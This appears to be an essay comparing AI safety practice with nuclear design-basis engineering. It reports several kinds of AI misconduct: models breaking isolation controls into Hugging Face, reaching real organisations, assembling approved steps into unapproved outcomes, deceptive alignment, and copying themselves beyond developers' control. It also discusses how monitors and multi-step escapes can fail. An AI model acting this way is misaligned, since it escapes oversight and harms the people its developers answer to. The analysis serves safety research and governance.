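The failure of the isolation controls is harder to classify. It looks like a failure within the design assumptions, since controls around a test of hacking ability should be able to withstand hacking. But without a figure for how capable a model the controls had to contain, outsiders cannot tell whether this model exceeded the design, just as nobody could say what level of safety the Dutch dikes of 1953 should have provided.

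OpenAI then required monitoring of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models. Constantin reports that the system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to the computing required. The company also began rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from December 2023.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names two recent signs of growing risk: the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. Only the first was a failure of safeguards. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance and paused work on Astra when the model appeared close to it. Reaching a threshold is therefore more like water reaching the warning mark on a flood gauge than water coming over a wall.

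A system that approved or blocked a model's actions one at a time failed because of a different assumption, that acceptable steps add up to an acceptable result. OpenAI found that a sequence could lead to an outcome nobody would have approved even when each step looked acceptable. Stricter checks on single actions would have helped little. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the system to monitor whole sequences of actions.

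eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed tests in which their models gained access to real organisations. These disclosures show that serious incidents can happen before release, when safeguards designed for the public are not yet in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes separate protections for research, internal use and release. The disclosures do not give a failure rate, because that would require knowing in how many comparable tests nothing went wrong.

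### Forecasts of AI ability

OpenAI's low estimate of one model's abilities shows that safeguards can depend on forecasts of what a model will be able to do. Suppose a developer expects its next model to solve 30% of a set of difficult hacking tasks and builds its isolation controls for that level of ability. If the model solves 90%, it may get past those controls.

A forecast can also be too high, and then the developer spends resources on protection it does not yet need. A safety case with a buffer for one year of expected improvement depends on the same kind of forecast. If a model improves past that buffer in four months and the developer reviews the case only once a year, the system will operate outside its stated scope for the remaining eight months.

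Developers can reduce this risk by reviewing a model both at fixed intervals and when its abilities change. Anthropic's policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

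## Whether design-basis reasoning carries over to AI

Researchers often compare AI with nuclear technology, mostly with nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and develops quickly and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity, for example by showing why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

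*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the objection by comparing AI with civil nuclear power. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the Japanese parliament's report on Fukushima and research on flood protection. But a nuclear design basis relies on assumptions about the hazard and the plant's backups, and several of these assumptions are doubtful for AI.

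### Attackers and models that adapt

The height of a tsunami does not depend on how well a plant is protected, but an attacker can look for the weakest safeguard. Suppose there are ten ways to misuse a model, and safeguards let through 1% of attempts on nine of them and 20% on the tenth. An attacker who picks a way at random succeeds 2.9% of the time, while one who has found the weak safeguard succeeds 20% of the time. If the developer cuts the rate for the other nine to 0.1%, the random attacker's success rate falls to 2.1%, but the other attacker's stays at 20%.

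A return period has little meaning for attacks, because their frequency depends on the defences. However, a design basis does not need one. American nuclear plants must also defend against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers that their guards have to stop, and they test the guards in mock attacks. AI developers describe attackers in a similar way when they set capability thresholds. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) treats cybersecurity as an especially rich source of methods for AI, including catalogues of the techniques that attackers use.

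A model that adapts to its tests poses a harder problem, one that seismologists don't face because a seismometer has no effect on the fault it measures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims until they can no longer stop it. They call the evidence for this tentative. If it happened, more tests of the same kind would not help.

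OpenAI's monitoring partly addresses this with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as well as its actions. Dung and Mai consider a related technique that finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. They warn that a model that became deceptive early in training might be able to trick it, and that using the technique in training might teach the model to deceive better.

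Developers can also respond to safeguards in ways that cancel their benefit. Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues (2022), in which investing in safety can increase the risk by encouraging competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

### Abilities that change within months

The frequency of large tsunamis on a coast stays roughly the same for centuries, so a design height can remain valid for the life of a plant. AI abilities change much faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A safety buffer meant to cover a year of progress at the old rate would last about nine months at 1.3 times that rate,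 six months at twice and four months at three times.

A rising hazard also makes a record without failures less informative. Suppose a safeguard has a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of failing, and that chance doubles every six months as models improve. The chance that it fails in the first two years is 0.1%, but over five years it is about 7%. With a constant hazard, the five-year chance would be 0.05%.

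Engineers faced a milder version of this problem in the dispute over stationarity. They responded by describing how the hazard changes, which is difficult for AI because even the present rate of change is uncertain. METR's main measure, a combined score from many benchmarks, puts the present rate at 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable choices in the analysis give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

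A design basis can still work for AI if, like a safety case, it has a stated scope and the developer reviews it when the model changes. In September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. This would require a review before training that could make the design basis out of date, although a model can also gain abilities in the middle of a run.

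### No older record to find

Geologists could extend the tsunami record near Fukushima by more than a thousand years because earlier tsunamis had left sand in the ground. Advanced AI has no older record to recover. The record of actual systems covers a few years, and most of it comes from models much weaker than today's.

Other evidence can fill part of the gap. Criminals and governments have attacked computer systems for decades, and Ee and colleagues recommend combining these real cases with attacks that research suggests are possible. This evidence is much more informative about human attackers than about a model acting on its own. Developers can also pool their incident data, as hydrologists pool data from rain gauges, but companies that use similar training methods may all miss the same kind of failure.

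A developer can also ask what a model could reach if it got out of control. If a test environment has no internet connection and holds no passwords for other systems, the possible damage is smaller whatever the model's aims are. This resembles estimating the largest possible earthquake from plate motion instead of from past earthquakes. The estimate depends on how well the developer knows the environment's connections, and a capable model may find one the developer missed.

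The Jogan evidence also shows that organisations can put off acting on evidence they already have, and this lesson holds despite the lack of a record. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that nuclear governance in Japan before 2011 encouraged "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'". Kierans and colleagues fear the same at AI companies that use their most advanced models internally, where regulators cannot see them.

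### Safeguards that fail together

Nuclear engineers can put a spare generator on a hill, where a flood that disables the main one is less likely to reach it. AI safeguards are harder to separate because several of them may depend on the same model or training method.

Ee and colleagues illustrate the danger with a B-52 bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one of them and the aircraft's break-up disabled two more, so only a low-voltage switch prevented a nuclear explosion.

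Dung and Mai show how much the benefit of using several safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and all must fail for harm to occur, the chance of harm is 1 in 10 billion if they are independent and 1 in 10 if they always fail together. If even 1% of attacks defeat all ten at once, the chance of harm is about 1 in 100, which is 100 million times higher than if they were independent, and adding an eleventh safeguard with the same weakness would not lower it.

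To see how far this applies to AI, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making models safe against seven conditions in which a technique might fail:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | 5 | 0 |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers by written principles | 6 | 0 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 | 0 |
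| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 | 1 |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns linked to concepts | 2 | 0 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1 | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the results | 2 | 0 |

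The first three techniques are the easiest to add to today's training methods, and they share five of the seven conditions, including early deception, a sudden jump in ability, and tasks that are as hard to judge as to perform. The only definite weakness that debate and representation engineering share is that a model may behave well in training and dangerously in new situations. The two could therefore complement each other, but Dung and Mai knew of no demonstration of debate in a leading general-purpose system.

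These counts come from reasoning rather than experiments, and some are debatable. For instance, Dung and Mai say in their text that iterated amplification may also be prone to deception and to collusion between AIs, which would raise its count to four. They left monitoring and safety tests out of the comparison.

That omission matters because some of the safeguards outside the comparison are easier to separate. A cut network cable, for example, works regardless of how a model was trained. But OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If a monitor and the model it watches come from the same training process, one flaw could affect both. A monitor from another company might share fewer flaws with the model, though it would probably have learned from similar data by similar methods.

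*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster showed the danger of adding external safety devices to an inherently unsafe reactor, and that developers should build good values into a model from the start of training. A safer model would need less protection, but nobody can yet verify a model's values well enough to rely on them alone. Separate safeguards also helped at Fukushima Daiichi, where Unit 6 kept its power because one backup stood apart from the rest.

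### Publishing limits and looking for cliff edges

A developer that cannot estimate how often attacks will occur can still publish which attackers, model abilities and kinds of access its safeguards must withstand. Outsiders can then tell whether a failure involved something the safeguards were meant to withstand. Koessler and colleagues describe a stricter public standard in the British nuclear industry, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. They consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI.

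Publishing too much detail would help attackers, and Ee and colleagues suggest restricting access to catalogues of attack methods. A developer could publish the class of attacker and give the details only to reviewers.

Publication may also have legal consequences. According to Kierans and colleagues, American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, even where common practice is worse. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough documentation lowers the legal risk for responsible developers. But a developer with weak safeguards might decide it is safer to write less down. No good evidence yet shows which effect is larger, or whether published limits reduce incidents.

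Searching for cliff edges also works when the frequency of an event is unknown. Suppose a model must complete five steps in a row to escape from a test environment. If it succeeds at each step half the time, it escapes in 3% of attempts. At 80% per step it escapes in 33% of attempts, and at 95% in 77%. A moderate improvement in the model can turn a rare escape into a likely one. Developers can look for the point where this happens by giving a test model more time, tools and help until it escapes.

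OpenAI is investing in automated tests in which its own models attack the boundaries of its research systems. These tests cannot show how well the boundaries would hold against a more skilled future model, although giving the test model extra help provides some idea.

### Stopping a model after a safeguard fails

Fukushima Daiichi had no procedure for losing all electrical power. The equivalent procedure for AI would assume that a model has got past its safeguards and set out how to stop it. OpenAI described such a plan in November 2026. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company trains its models without an internet connection and stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For other problems in research, it can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

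Detection and decisions can take much longer than the halt itself. OpenAI allows 30 minutes for raising an alert. Under its August rules, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. The whole process could take an hour, with the halt taking up about 1% of that time. An automatic stop avoids most of this delay but will sometimes interrupt harmless work.

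AI developers have one advantage over reactor operators, because a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, while a model does nothing once its computers stop running it. They lose this advantage if the model has copied itself to computers they do not control. A drill on a cooperative model would show that the shutdown switch works, but not whether the developer can detect and stop a model that is hiding its activity. There is little public evidence on that question so far.

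### Evidence that forces a review

TEPCO had no rule for what new evidence would require it to raise its defences, so its managers could ask for more research instead. AI developers have written some such rules, but disputes about them show that they are hard to word. In its framework, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model that reached the Critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have passed this point. OpenAI determined only on 7 August that a different model, Astra, might have reached the level.

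Anthropic's threshold for AI research is numerical, a doubling of the rate of progress, but it was still unclear whether the threshold had been reached. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated from one of the report's indicators that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97.

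A threshold that depends on the best estimate is open to this kind of argument. A developer could instead commit to act when the upper end of the uncertainty range passes the threshold. METR's main estimate in November had a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the company would have had to act even though the central figure was 1.9. This rule would produce more false alarms, which are acceptable if they lead to a review but harder to justify if they lead to a long halt in development.

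### Who decides and who checks

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets an internal advisory group recommend safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These steps make it harder to overlook a problem, but the people who decide still work for the company that bears the cost of delay, as TEPCO's managers did in 2008.

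METR's work at Anthropic is a stronger check. Its staff spent over eleven weeks there, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the assessment. In May, METR (2026) also said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly framed questions.

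The public has to take much of the November assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that there were redactions and describe the kinds of evidence removed. A regulator with the right to see the full data would give the public more assurance without revealing the data to competitors. METR can publish criticism but has no power to delay a model.

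New laws make some outside checks compulsory. The New York RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It requires AI developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California already requires reports within 15 days. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is about 0.2% of the smallest covered company's yearly revenue, so the law's effect may depend more on publicity than on the penalty. The reports could also help build the record of failures that AI lacks.

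Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits of large developers every year from 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Nobody knows yet whether such audits will find problems that developers missed or concealed. At Hamaoka, a nuclear regulator with legal powers conducted reviews for years without uncovering the manipulated earthquake data.
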